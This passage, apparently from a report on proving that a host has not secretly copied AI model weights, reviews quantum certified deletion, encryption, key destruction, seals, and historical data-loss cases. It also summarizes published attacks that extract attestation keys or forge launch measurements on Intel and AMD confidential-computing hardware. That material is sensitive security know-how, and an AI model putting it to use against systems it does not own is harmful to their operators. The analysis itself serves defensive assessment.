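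*Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Cheng and Guo, 2025) gives an example with eight qubits. The first basis has the values 0 and 1, and the second has + and −.

| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value prepared | 1 | 0 | + | + | − | 1 | 1 | − |
| Purpose | mask | mask | check | check | check | mask | mask | check |
| Result when the holder deletes | random | random | + | + | − | random | random | − |

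The mask values are 1, 0, 1 and 1. They include an odd number of ones, so the owner flips the secret bit. With an even number, the owner would leave it unchanged. The owner then encrypts the resulting bit and the list of bases, and sends both with the qubits. Somebody with the decryption key can read the bases, measure the four mask qubits and undo the flip.

To delete the secret, the holder measures all eight qubits in the second basis and reports the results. The owner looks only at the four checks, which should read +, +, −, −. The measurement also replaces the mask values with random results, so the secret is gone even if the holder later gets the key.

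A cheat who doesn't know the bases can't measure the checks alone. One who measures everything in the first basis learns the mask but destroys the check values, and then has to guess them. With four checks this works one time in 16, and with 100 checks one time in about 10³⁰. To cover every other strategy as well, Broadbent and Islam used an uncertainty relation. In simplified form, for n qubits, it is:

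H(X | E) + H(Z | Z′) ≥ n

The first term measures how uncertain the first-basis values X remain to somebody who has everything the cheat kept, E. The second measures how much the true second-basis values Z differ from the reported ones, Z′. The two terms use different versions of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. To pass, a cheat must make the second term small, which forces the first to be large. This guarantees that nobody can both produce a valid certificate and recover the secret. A holder can still keep the data by refusing to issue a certificate, but the owner then knows that it has no proof of deletion.

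Broadbent and Islam considered their scheme feasible with the technology of the time, since an honest user only has to prepare and measure single qubits. Storing the data for later use also requires keeping the qubits undisturbed, which is much harder.

*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2021) later extended certified deletion to public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. Bartusek and Khurana showed how to add it to many existing types of encryption, so that once the data's holder produces a valid deletion certificate, even unlimited computing power cannot recover the data. Kundu and Tan designed a version for users who don't trust their own quantum devices, which could matter to an inspector whose instruments have spent time in the host's building.

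Kalai and Raizes removed the owner's need for quantum equipment. The owner exchanges ordinary messages with the host's quantum computer, which prepares the required state without revealing the state's secret description to the host. But the messages are classical data that the host can keep, and together they determine the state, so somebody with unlimited computing power could work out the secret from them even after deletion. The guarantee therefore depends on a mathematical problem, known as learning with errors, remaining too hard for quantum computers.

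### Detecting theft without destroying the data

Issuing a deletion certificate destroys the data, so it doesn't help an owner who wants to keep the data stored and check whether anyone has stolen them. No test can show whether ordinary data have been stolen, because "a perfect copy leaves no evidence" (Goyal and Raizes, 2025, *Proofs of No Intrusion*). Goyal and Raizes add that all 50 US states require companies to notify people affected by a data breach, although no company can perfectly detect what an intruder copied.

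Goyal and Raizes designed a test for quantum data that leaves the data intact. They define its security with a game. A storage provider holds a quantum ciphertext and passes the owner's tests for a while. Then a hacker breaks in, and the provider and the hacker divide the quantum data between them however they like. The provider takes one last test, while the hacker gets the decryption key and unlimited computing power. The scheme is secure if there is only a negligible chance that the provider passes and the hacker also reads the message.

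The simplest version of the test uses a *superposition*, a quantum state that combines many bit strings, all from a secret set. The owner sends a scrambled program that outputs the same random password for every string in the set and no password for any other string. The provider runs the program on the superposition and reads the password. Because every string gives the same password, reading it doesn't disturb the superposition, so the owner can repeat the test with a new password at any time. If a hacker had taken enough of the state to decrypt the message, the provider could no longer produce the password.

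Scrambling a program this thoroughly requires very strong mathematical assumptions. Goyal and Raizes's main contribution was a test that needs only *fully homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them.

Progress has been quick since then. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (2026) contains a publicly verifiable version of the test. Kalai and Raizes combined testing with uploading by ordinary messages, and added a way to retrieve the data while deleting them from the server. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, October 2026) shows how somebody with no quantum hardware can direct private computations on an untrusted quantum server. One application is leasing a decryption key in the form of a quantum state. The customer later gives up the key through an exchange of ordinary messages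 and can then no longer decrypt. All of this work is theoretical and presupposes a server with a capable quantum computer and a lasting quantum memory.

### Why weights in use remain exposed

Certified deletion works only if the holder of the ciphertext produces the deletion certificate before receiving the key. Broadbent and Islam note that a holder who already had the key could read the message without disturbing the ciphertext and then produce a convincing certificate. Hiroka and colleagues call this limitation unavoidable.

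In the eight-qubit example, a holder with the key knows that qubits 1, 2, 6 and 7 are the mask, measures them in the first basis, reads 1, 0, 1, 1 and recovers the secret. Measuring a qubit in the basis it was prepared in doesn't change it, so all eight are still as the owner made them. The holder writes down the secret, then carries out the normal deletion and sends a valid certificate.

Cheng and Guo tried to repair this with a scheme in which the holder can either read the message or certify its deletion, but not both. An honest reader succeeds only half the time, and the owner catches a dishonest reader half the time. They argue that no perfect version is possible, because it would also provide a perfect *quantum seal* (a message that nobody can read without leaving evidence), which earlier work had ruled out.

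Even a perfect repair would not help an owner whose model has run on someone else's machines. Running a model normally means decrypting its weights, and under such a scheme a host that has decrypted the weights could not issue a certificate, even if it was honest. The certificate would work for a host that stored the weights and never used them.

Today's accelerators need model weights as ordinary classical data, however the owner delivers them. Once the weights are in that form, cryptography cannot prove that no copy remains. The same limit applies to theft tests and leased keys. Returning a quantum key prevents further decryption but does not affect weights that the host has already decrypted and saved.

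In theory, a server could avoid the problem by never decrypting the weights. Bartusek and Khurana describe a server that computes on encrypted quantum data, returns the encrypted result, reverses its calculation and then certifies deletion. Their guarantee holds only if the server behaves honestly while it computes, which the owner of a hosted model cannot assume. Goyal and Raizes also mention *secure software leasing*, in which the program is a quantum state and the owner checks at the end of the lease that the customer has not copied it. Either approach would require running the model on a quantum computer, and no existing one could run a model with a trillion parameters.

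### What ordinary encryption changes

Ordinary encryption can't stop a host from copying a file or prove that the host deleted it, but it can make the copy useless without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. If the host only ever had encrypted weights, the owner needs to know whether the key or the decrypted weights were ever exposed, rather than whether anyone copied the file.

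Encryption may solve this problem for a stored backup. If the owner encrypted the weights before sending them and never let the key leave its own premises, the host cannot run them even with full possession of the drives. The remaining question is whether the key got out, which depends on the owner's security. The owner can investigate that with its own records and has little need for the host's logs.

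While a model is running, its weights have to be readable somewhere on the site. If the host's software handles the encryption key, encryption doesn't protect the weights from the host. If only a protected processor handles the key, the protection is as good as that processor's resistance to physical attack, which researchers have tested in the laboratory.

The probability that the host has a usable copy can be no higher than the sum of three others:

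P(usable copy) ≤ P(key exposed) + P(decrypted weights exposed) + P(encryption broken)

If an owner put these at 1%, 4% and 0.1% (invented numbers), the total would be at most 5.1%. The formula doesn't provide a way to estimate them, but it lets the owner concentrate on the few places where the key or the readable weights existed, instead of tracing every drive, backup and cable that ever carried the file.

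Two of the three probabilities, that the key leaks and that somebody breaks the encryption, can grow after the contract ends because the host can keep the ciphertext. An owner who relies on encryption is therefore predicting that neither will happen while the weights remain valuable.

### Destroying the key

An owner who wants encrypted data gone can destroy the key instead of the data. If every copy uses the same key, destroying it makes them all unreadable, including copies the owner doesn't know about, whereas a proof of secure erasure covers only the machine it tests. If nobody outside the owner's control ever decrypted the weights, destroying the key comes about as close to establishing the absence of copies as ordinary data allow.

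The key is also ordinary data, so nobody can prove that no other copy of it exists, just as nobody can prove this of the weights. Destroying the key instead of the weights reduces the data to account for from terabytes to 32 bytes, which helps if the key was only ever stored in a few places that the owner controlled. It doesn't help if the host's staff could have read the key, because a certificate that they destroyed it is no better evidence than a certificate that they destroyed the weights. The owner also has to account for backups of the key and for any other key that could decrypt a stored copy of it.

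In principle, an owner could apply certified deletion to the encryption key instead of the weights. Encoding a 256-bit key in a quantum state is far easier than encoding a terabyte of weights. Once the host produced a valid deletion certificate, the encrypted weights on its drives would be unreadable as long as the ordinary encryption held. But the host would have to delete the key before it had ever been able to read it, so this could cover a host that only stored the weights, but not one that ran them.

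Destroying a key does nothing to weights that somebody has already decrypted. Changing keys regularly doesn't help the way changing a stolen password does, because the old key still decrypts any saved copy of the old ciphertext. A single exposure at any time during hosting is enough for someone to steal a copy, which keeps its value until the model is out of date.

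## What laboratory attacks on protected hardware and seals show

To run a model in someone else's building without giving the host a readable copy, the model's owner needs a processor there that works on the decrypted weights but keeps them from the host. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with features meant for this. Since 2025, researchers with cheap equipment have repeatedly defeated the Intel and AMD features, and in several cases the model owner's remote check would still have passed.

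### What the hardware promises

Confidential computing depends on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading a protected region of memory. Many designs also encrypt that region (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a server with others). AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

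The owner also has to know that the machine at the other end has this protection switched on. The hardware is meant to confirm this through *attestation*, a signed statement of what it is and what software it is running. Each chip derives a signing key from its own secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attraction is that one company can run the chip, another can secure it, and a separate customer can control the data.

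With a hosted model, it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends the file to the host.
2. The host's server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software that started, called a launch measurement, and signs a report containing it.
3. The owner checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
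4. If both are right, the owner sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators over another encrypted connection.

If every step works, the host never has the weights in readable form, and the owner relies on the manufacturer's engineering instead of the host's logs. The owner's main evidence is then a valid attestation. If a host that can read the weights would pass the check as often as a host that can't, the likelihood ratio of that evidence is 1.

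### Three attacks from 2025

All three attacks used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. An attacker must open the server to install one, and must also control the server's ordinary software. A host with full possession of the server can do both, but a visiting technician may be unable to do either.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the interposer for Battering RAM for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and used it against both Intel and AMD servers. Intel says in its statement on the attack that the researchers could read and change SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven says that anyone with physical access to a server's motherboard, such as maintenance staff, could do this "without leaving any trace". That can't be quite true while the interposer is still in the machine, because someone who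 opens the lid could find it. But SecurityWeek notes that it can sit there without drawing attention, and the host controls when the server is opened.

In **WireTap**, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue recovered the attestation key that an SGX server uses to sign statements about itself, just by observing the traffic between processor and memory. SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that extracting the key took under 45 minutes.

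Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. A team from the same two universities then extended WireTap to the DDR5 memory in current servers, in an attack called TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup that cost less than $1,000, built with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It could observe only one memory channel, on a type of server that needs at least 16. One channel was enough because a key is tiny and the team needed to watch the machine sign only one statement.

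Researchers extracted keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was "UpToDate", which is supposed to mean that a machine has all its security updates. They also recovered signing keys from software in a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, although AMD had added a feature to these processors to hide the encrypted memory from the host's software.

Accounts of the time needed differ, partly because they describe different attacks. SecurityWeek gives 45 minutes for WireTap, whereas Schneier on Security carries a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The researchers' poster gives no time. The difference matters when a repair technician is alone with a server for a quarter of an hour, but hardly matters when a host has the server for three years.

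| Attack | Protected hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Ability to read and change SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
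| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory and a forged launch measurement |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to third-generation Xeon processors, and lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 for the TEE.fail attack.

### Attestations that passed

The stolen attestation keys matter more to an owner than the memory contents. Chuang and colleagues could use one to sign any statement, including a false claim that an unprotected computer was a genuine TDX machine. The check succeeded because the key's certificate was real.

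The researchers tried this on services that people use. One was BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system that handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. Another was dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. Two applications built on it, one of them a front end for a language model, passed both Intel's and Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. To pass Nvidia's, the researchers presented an attestation from an accelerator in a different computer as if it were their own.

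A host that can forge an attestation does not need to extract a terabyte of weights from a running machine. It can present the forged attestation when the owner asks for one, and the owner will send it the key that decrypts the weights. The owner's records would show a normal, successful start.

**DDRop**, an attack that researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, is even closer to the case of a secret copy. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say that the parts cost $159 per device, excluding labour and development, and that the hardware takes minutes to install. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. It exploits the lack of a guarantee called *freshness*. The processor can confirm that the contents of memory are encrypted, but not that they are the latest version, so it may use old data.

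On Intel TDX, the team used this to switch someone else's protected virtual machine into a debugging mode and copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. An owner who requested attestations before and after the theft would have received the same result both times, so the likelihood ratio for this attack is 1.

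The team also started a virtual machine running software they had chosen, and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted virtual machine. The genuine processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement, so nobody had to steal a signing key.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers showed the memory theft only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode, which adds a cryptographic check on the contents of memory, blocks tampering with other customers' virtual machines but not the forged measurement. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. All of these laboratory results show what a host could do with particular processors, and are not evidence that any cloud company or government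 has done it to a customer.

### Attacks without opening the machine

Two other results from 2026 needed no interposer. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed *Fabricked*, a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. The weakness was in how the server configures itself at startup, using firmware that the host controls. The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5 processors, and AMD also listed updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

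The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, about eight months before it became public. This delay is normal practice and gives the manufacturer time to prepare a fix. In the meantime, however, an owner could have received a clean attestation from a machine that several people already knew how to exploit, because "up to date" can only refer to flaws the manufacturer has already fixed.

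*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip's attestation keys derive from this secret. An update may fix the flaw, but anyone who has already extracted the secret still has it. Since a host can keep the encrypted weights, an owner who relies on this hardware has to worry about future flaws as well as present ones.

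### The memory inside the accelerator

The attacks so far targeted processors and their main memory. But while a model runs, its weights are mostly in accelerator memory. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for accelerators with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but sources conflict on whether these chips encrypt their own memory.

Memory on Hopper accelerators does not seem to be encrypted. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), who examined the H100, explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that code and data must ultimately be unencrypted in its memory for the chip to process them. Encryption protects the data on the way from the processor to the accelerator. After that, the protection is physical, because the memory is in the same sealed package as the computing chip, with no socket where somebody could insert a board.

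Opening that package to probe the connections inside is outside the threat model (the list of attacks a design is meant to resist). Gu and colleagues call such an attack technically challenging, with a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. This makes the accelerator a much harder target than a memory module, but it is difficult to say how much it would deter a state. A state can accept ruining some chips while it practises, and a host can report a ruined accelerator as an ordinary hardware failure.

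Whether Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this memory remains unsettled, because Gu and colleagues studied the H100 and Nvidia leaves many technical details of its system undocumented. The researchers had to work out much of the design by intercepting messages between components and comparing them with patents. A frontier model needs a group of accelerators, but they tested only one at a time because their server did not yet support the protection across several.

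Even well-encrypted accelerator memory would not be enough to protect the weights. Nvidia's protection depends on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the accelerator. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of this virtual machine effectively undermines the accelerator's protection too. The owner's weights pass through the virtual machine, so an attacker who controls it can copy them there without touching the accelerator.

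### What the manufacturers say

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but say they never promised that their products would withstand such attacks. Intel points to a 2021 document stating that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical capabilities. Intel did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and later said that TEE.fail did not change its position.

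AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop. But Fabricked needed no physical access, and AMD gave it a catalogue number and issued updates.

The distinction is reasonable for the customers the manufacturers have in mind. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers and perhaps a dishonest administrator, and the cloud company guards its buildings. Sakurai argues that these attacks become harder the more strictly a site guards its machines, and that they are impossible for someone who can't reach the hardware. Attestation gives considerable protection to an owner whose host guards its machines well, because an outsider would have to defeat both the building's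 security and the chip's.

The need for physical access is much less reassuring when the suspect is the host. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider". The ways they list of getting the brief access an attacker needs include a government ordering a data center to let its people in. Chuang and colleagues found many services that use trusted execution environments (TEEs) precisely to avoid trusting the operator, although the hardware relies on the operator for its physical security. They write in their poster that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud."

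The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, was similarly cautious before TEE.fail became public. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) sets out guidelines for cloud providers and describes the risks that remain for users even if providers follow them.

### Fixes proposed in 2026

The thorough fix would be better encryption. Sakurai attributes both TEE.fail and Battering RAM largely to the processor encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way every time. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this type of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, about one two-thousandth the size of Mistral's Large 4. Intel changed the design to protect a terabyte.

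Having both would require redesigned chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware. Intel recommends its stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. That was sound advice in 2025 and still helps, but DDRop could forge a launch measurement in that mode.

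Most other proposals try to establish where a machine is. In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, an organization signs a certificate for the unique ID of each processor it manages. Anyone verifying an attestation also checks that the ID belongs to a machine on that organization's list. This check added about five milliseconds in tests. An attacker could no longer pass off a key stolen from a server in a garage as one from a guarded data center, because the stolen key is tied to a chip that isn't on the list.

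Intel and AMD have comparable mechanisms. Intel's lets a machine's owner sign for it, and AMD's gives registered cloud companies their own signing key. Another proposal uses a separate security chip in the server, which takes longer to check and adds a component that could have flaws. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency services have started verifying locations or keeping lists of approved processors.

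None of this helps against a host that attacks its own machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the managing organization's hardware, on the grounds that each organization is responsible for its own security. If the host signs the certificates, the owner learns only that the weights are on a machine in the host's possession, which was the original worry. The certificates would be useful if someone the owner trusts both signed them and guarded the machines.

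### Seals

An owner who can't stop the host from opening a server might still hope to find out that it happened. A *tamper-evident seal*, such as a numbered strap through a cabinet's handles or a label that tears when peeled off, is meant to show that something has been opened.

Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne (both US national laboratories), tested 244 kinds of seals and found ways to defeat them, typically within minutes and with inexpensive tools. Defeating a seal meant getting past it, then restoring or replacing it so that the usual inspection would miss the change.

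Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, studied the seals on New Jersey's voting machines and published his findings in 2011. He had shown that he could remove the seals and put them back without leaving obvious signs. He concluded that the way the state used them was not at all effective, and stressed that a seal's effectiveness depends on the procedure for applying and inspecting it. An inspector who checks only that a strap is there will accept a copy.

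The results depend on the skill of the inspector and the attacker as well as on the seal. An inspector who knows the common attacks, has handled tampered seals, and compares each seal with a detailed photograph should catch more tampering. But a host with full possession of the hardware can buy the same seals and practise on them, so it would be unwise to assume a high detection probability without tests against an equally skilled opponent.

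Some devices react to intrusion instead of just recording it. Banks store their keys in security modules that can erase the keys when a sensor detects that somebody has opened the case. Protecting AI servers the same way would avoid relying on an inspector's eyesight, but it would be awkward because the enclosure has to let out a lot of heat and technicians need to open it to replace failed parts. A state could buy these enclosures to practise on too, at greater expense.

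Even a seal that nobody can defeat covers only the openings it closes, and only after it is attached. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that an attacker could plant an interposer while a server is in transit or before it goes into service, and the owner's inspector would then seal it in. Fabricked doesn't require opening the server, so a host could use it to read protected memory while every seal on the cabinet remained genuine and intact.

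## Recovered equipment, promised deletions and copies that surfaced later

Laboratory attacks show what a host could do with a machine in its possession, while investigators of real losses have tried to work out what somebody actually did. In two well-documented cases, the US government recovered equipment and had to judge whether anyone had copied the data on it. In other cases, the victims had only a promise that the other side had deleted its copy.

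### The Veterans Affairs laptop

On 3 May 2006, burglars took a laptop and an external hard drive from the Maryland home of an analyst at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information* (2006), the VA data were on the external drive, without encryption or a password, and none were on the laptop, although the case became known as a laptop theft.

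The analyst thought the drive held an extract with about 26 million records, 19.6 million of them with Social Security numbers, and a benefits file on more than 2.8 million living veterans. He couldn't remember whether he had deleted the larger file before the burglary. Investigators used CDs and a flash drive that the burglars had left behind to work out what might have been on the drive. The inspectors displayed and printed parts of the data without the statistics program that, according to an early written statement by a VA official, protected most of the critical data and made them hard to access.

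The equipment was missing for 56 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Veterans’ Data Appear Secure, FBI Says, After a Stolen Computer Is Recovered*, a tipster who had seen posters offering a $50,000 reward contacted a police detective he knew. The FBI recovered the laptop and the drive on 28 June. It soon announced that a preliminary review had found the database intact and not accessed since the theft, and that a thorough examination was under way. On 11 July, the Inspector General wrote that his office and the FBI were "highly confident" that the files had not been compromised. Six days later, the FBI's internet crime center, IC3, said in *Theft of Data from the Department of Veterans Affairs* (2006) that the examination indicated the data had "not been compromised in any way".

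Examining the stolen laptop's drive could not prove that nobody had read the veterans' data. Abramson (2006) reported in *Stolen Laptop with Veterans' Information Returned* that, according to forensics experts, a standard attempt to view or copy the files would leave traces that the FBI could see. But Beryl Howell of the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg told him that a clever thief could copy the drive without altering the files or their metadata (the dates and other details stored with them), a method known as forensic imaging. The commentary *"We recovered the laptop!" ... so what?* called it ironic that investigators had used the same method to show that nobody had read the data.

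The FBI could therefore rule out a careless copy, but to rule out a careful one it had to rely on what it knew about the thieves. Accordingly, the Inspector General's statement cites "all the facts gathered thus far" as well as the forensic results. The police later arrested two men and said the pair had not set out to steal a laptop and didn't know what it contained until the case was publicized, according to SC Media's *VA laptop thieves apprehended*. This makes a careful copy less likely in the first weeks, but the drive stayed missing for another 37 days after the VA announced the theft on 22 May, and anyone who had it during that time could have learned from the news what it was worth.

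The formula for a clean inspection gives very different results for different suspects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 1% chance that a burglar had copied the drive and a 95% chance that the examiners would have noticed if he had. A clean result then lowers the probability of a copy to about 0.05%. If an intelligence service had held the same drive for the same 56 days, with a 50% chance that it made a copy and a 5% chance that the examiners would notice, the probability after a clean result would still be about 49%. The FBI's confidence was probably justified, but mainly because the suspects were burglars.

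The VA's secretary, James Nicholson, had asked Congress for $160 million for a year of credit monitoring for the veterans. After the recovery, he said he was considering a cheaper technology that checks whether anyone is misusing a set of data. This kind of check looks for use of a copy rather than traces of copying. It can work for stolen identities because a fraudster has to deal with a bank or a shop to profit from them, but someone who steals model weights can use them without dealing with anyone outside.

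The clean finding did not end the lawsuits either. In January 2009, the VA agreed to pay $20 million, subject to a judge's approval, to settle a suit that had asked for $1,000 for every veteran whose data were put at risk. Nextgov's *VA agrees to pay $20M in laptop theft case* (2009) reported the settlement alongside the forensic finding that the criminals had not accessed sensitive data. The veterans had sued over their exposure to risk and nobody had to show that a copy existed, so the settlement is not evidence that the criminals had accessed the data.

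### The EP-3 in China

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, a surveillance aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The pilot landed the damaged plane at Lingshui airfield on Hainan Island 29 minutes later, and China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two governments disputed, among other things, whether China had a right to inspect the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). CBS News reported that China refused to let the Americans fly the plane home and that it came back in pieces.

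This case is much closer to the problem of a distrusted host. A foreign state had full possession of the equipment for weeks, knew what it had and had good reason to study it. One Navy report, which the government released with parts censored, did not assess the damage from the secrets that China had probably obtained. *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (The Intercept, 2017) made public a classified review from July 2001 in which a joint team from the Navy and the National Security Agency did assess that damage. The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson told The Intercept that the intelligence losses may not have been seismic, but he considered the review valuable.

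The U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* starts from a worst case, in which China fully exploits everything it obtained and uses it to maximum advantage. The team counted material as lost without waiting for proof of copying. For instance, it counted a laptop with a worldwide list of radar sites as compromised because the crew had left it on board.

The team's harder task was to establish what had been on the plane. The Navy had no system for tracking which software and documents each aircraft carried, and the inventories were too vague to show what was on the computers. The team therefore relied on the crew's memories, and promised crew members confidentiality so that they would speak freely. It interviewed them again more than 30 days after their first debriefing, by which time their accounts were less accurate. The team was less confident about the contents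 of electronic media and personal notes than about other losses.

#### What the broken drives showed

Two computers provided the best evidence of what China had done. One was a portable computer for processing the digital signals that connect radars and missile batteries to their controllers. The other was a laptop with the NSA's signal-analysis tools and their source code. Both came back with hard drives that were shattered inside, although the laptop had no visible damage and the portable computer's drive looked intact from the outside.

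The crew had tried to destroy both machines before leaving the plane, so they might have broken the drives themselves. To find out, the team had the crew's efforts re-enacted at the Aberdeen Test Center, a military laboratory:

1. Testers obtained matching or similar computers and rebuilt the parts of the cabin that the machines had hit.
2. They threw the portable computer to the floor from a height of about five feet, once and then four more times.
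3. They dropped a laptop from a table so that it bounced off a chair, then had somebody weighing 180 to 200 pounds stamp on it until it broke.
4. They put in new drives between stages, to see which action did the most damage.

The drops did not damage the portable computer's drive. Technical experts also concluded that the crew had not broken the laptop's drives. The team therefore believed that China had copied the laptop's drives before destroying them, and had exploited the portable computer before shattering its drive. Two special circuit boards were also missing from the portable computer.

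The inference is reasonable, but the copying itself left no evidence. The team found evidence of destruction, established that the crew had not caused it, and judged that a state holding an American intelligence computer was unlikely to smash the drives without reading them first. If China had copied the drives and returned them undamaged, the team would have had only its worst-case assumption. A host that wants to keep running an owner's model has a good reason to leave the drives intact.

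The crew had damaged a third computer, a supervisor's laptop, much more severely, but the team still could not rule out that China had recovered data from it. None of the re-enactments did enough damage to show that recovery was impossible.

#### Signs of inspection

Specialists removed and examined more than 500 pieces of equipment from the returned aircraft and checked about 300 for tampering. Some signs were obvious. Chinese engineers had put one piece back upside down and left others without screws. Their work on some computer boards and chips was visible only under a microscope.

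Both kinds of evidence came from the same host and the same aircraft. The difference seems to have been how careful the engineers were, or whether they cared about being noticed at all. Nobody could have counted any work that was too careful to show even under a microscope. Similarly, according to the review, the specialists found no listening devices but said that one could have been undetectable.

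The team also looked for indirect evidence in China's behaviour, because a country that learns which of its signals an adversary can read may change them. By July 2001, the NSA had detected no such change in the communications of China or any other country. The team did not take this as a sign that China had learned nothing. The NSA had not expected major changes, and the team thought it might take several years to judge how China was using the material. The lack of reaction was also weak evidence because some targets had changed nothing after earlier losses, while others had stopped transmitting or moved to other channels.

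Much of what the team knew depended on China's cooperation. The review says that if China had not returned certain equipment, including the two computers, the crew's fading memories could easily have made the findings less accurate. Investigators would learn much less from a host that hid its work better or returned nothing.

#### Why the keys mattered less

The crew threw an estimated 95% of the encryption keys and codebooks into the sea. They tore up 16 others by hand and scattered the pieces around the cabin. American experts had shown that people could reassemble paper torn this way, and some pieces did not come back with the plane. The team assumed China had these keys.

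It nevertheless rated the damage to American encryption as low, because the keys were easy to replace. Within 15 hours of the landing, the authorities had replaced every exposed key except the worldwide key for the GPS navigation system, which had 250,000 users and took until 12 April. The old keys could unlock only about two days of messages. The NSA checked with the networks concerned and learned that they had sent little that weekend, mostly reports that went out of date quickly.

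The designers of this encryption equipment assumed from the start that it would fall into enemy hands, but the people responsible for the surveillance software assumed that a crew would always protect or destroy the software in time. The review attributes much of the damage to the second assumption and recommends designing such systems so that a captured laptop is useless to its captor.

The same distinction applies to model weights. Replacing stolen weights doesn't stop the stolen copy from working. A new model makes the old one less valuable, but only gradually. The review used a three-step scale based on recovery, where "high" meant grave damage that could not be recovered from. It rated the loss of tactical surveillance methods as medium because the NSA could recover with a concerted effort. It is hard to see how an AI company could make a similar recovery after its best model had been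 copied.

### Promises to delete

When data are on someone else's machines, the data's owner may have nothing to examine and must decide whether to believe a promise of deletion. In three prominent cases, people received such promises and later learned that at least one copy had survived.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, obtained data on Facebook users from Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher who had collected it through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated the data covered up to 87 million people. After *The Guardian* reported on the arrangement in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan, the firm and its former employee Christopher Wylie certified that they had. Wylie later said he only had to tick a box on a form and send it back, and that Facebook did nothing to check.

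Evidence that copies remained came from former insiders and journalists. In March 2018, *The New York Times* reported that it had seen some of the raw data, and that a former employee had recently seen hundreds of gigabytes on Cambridge Analytica's servers. Facebook said it had received reports that not all of the data had been deleted, while Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted the data. Facebook then sent in auditors from Stroz Friedberg, Howell's old firm. They left the London office at the request of the UK's data protection regulator, which was starting its own investigation. Even a completed audit could have found only copies that were still in the office.

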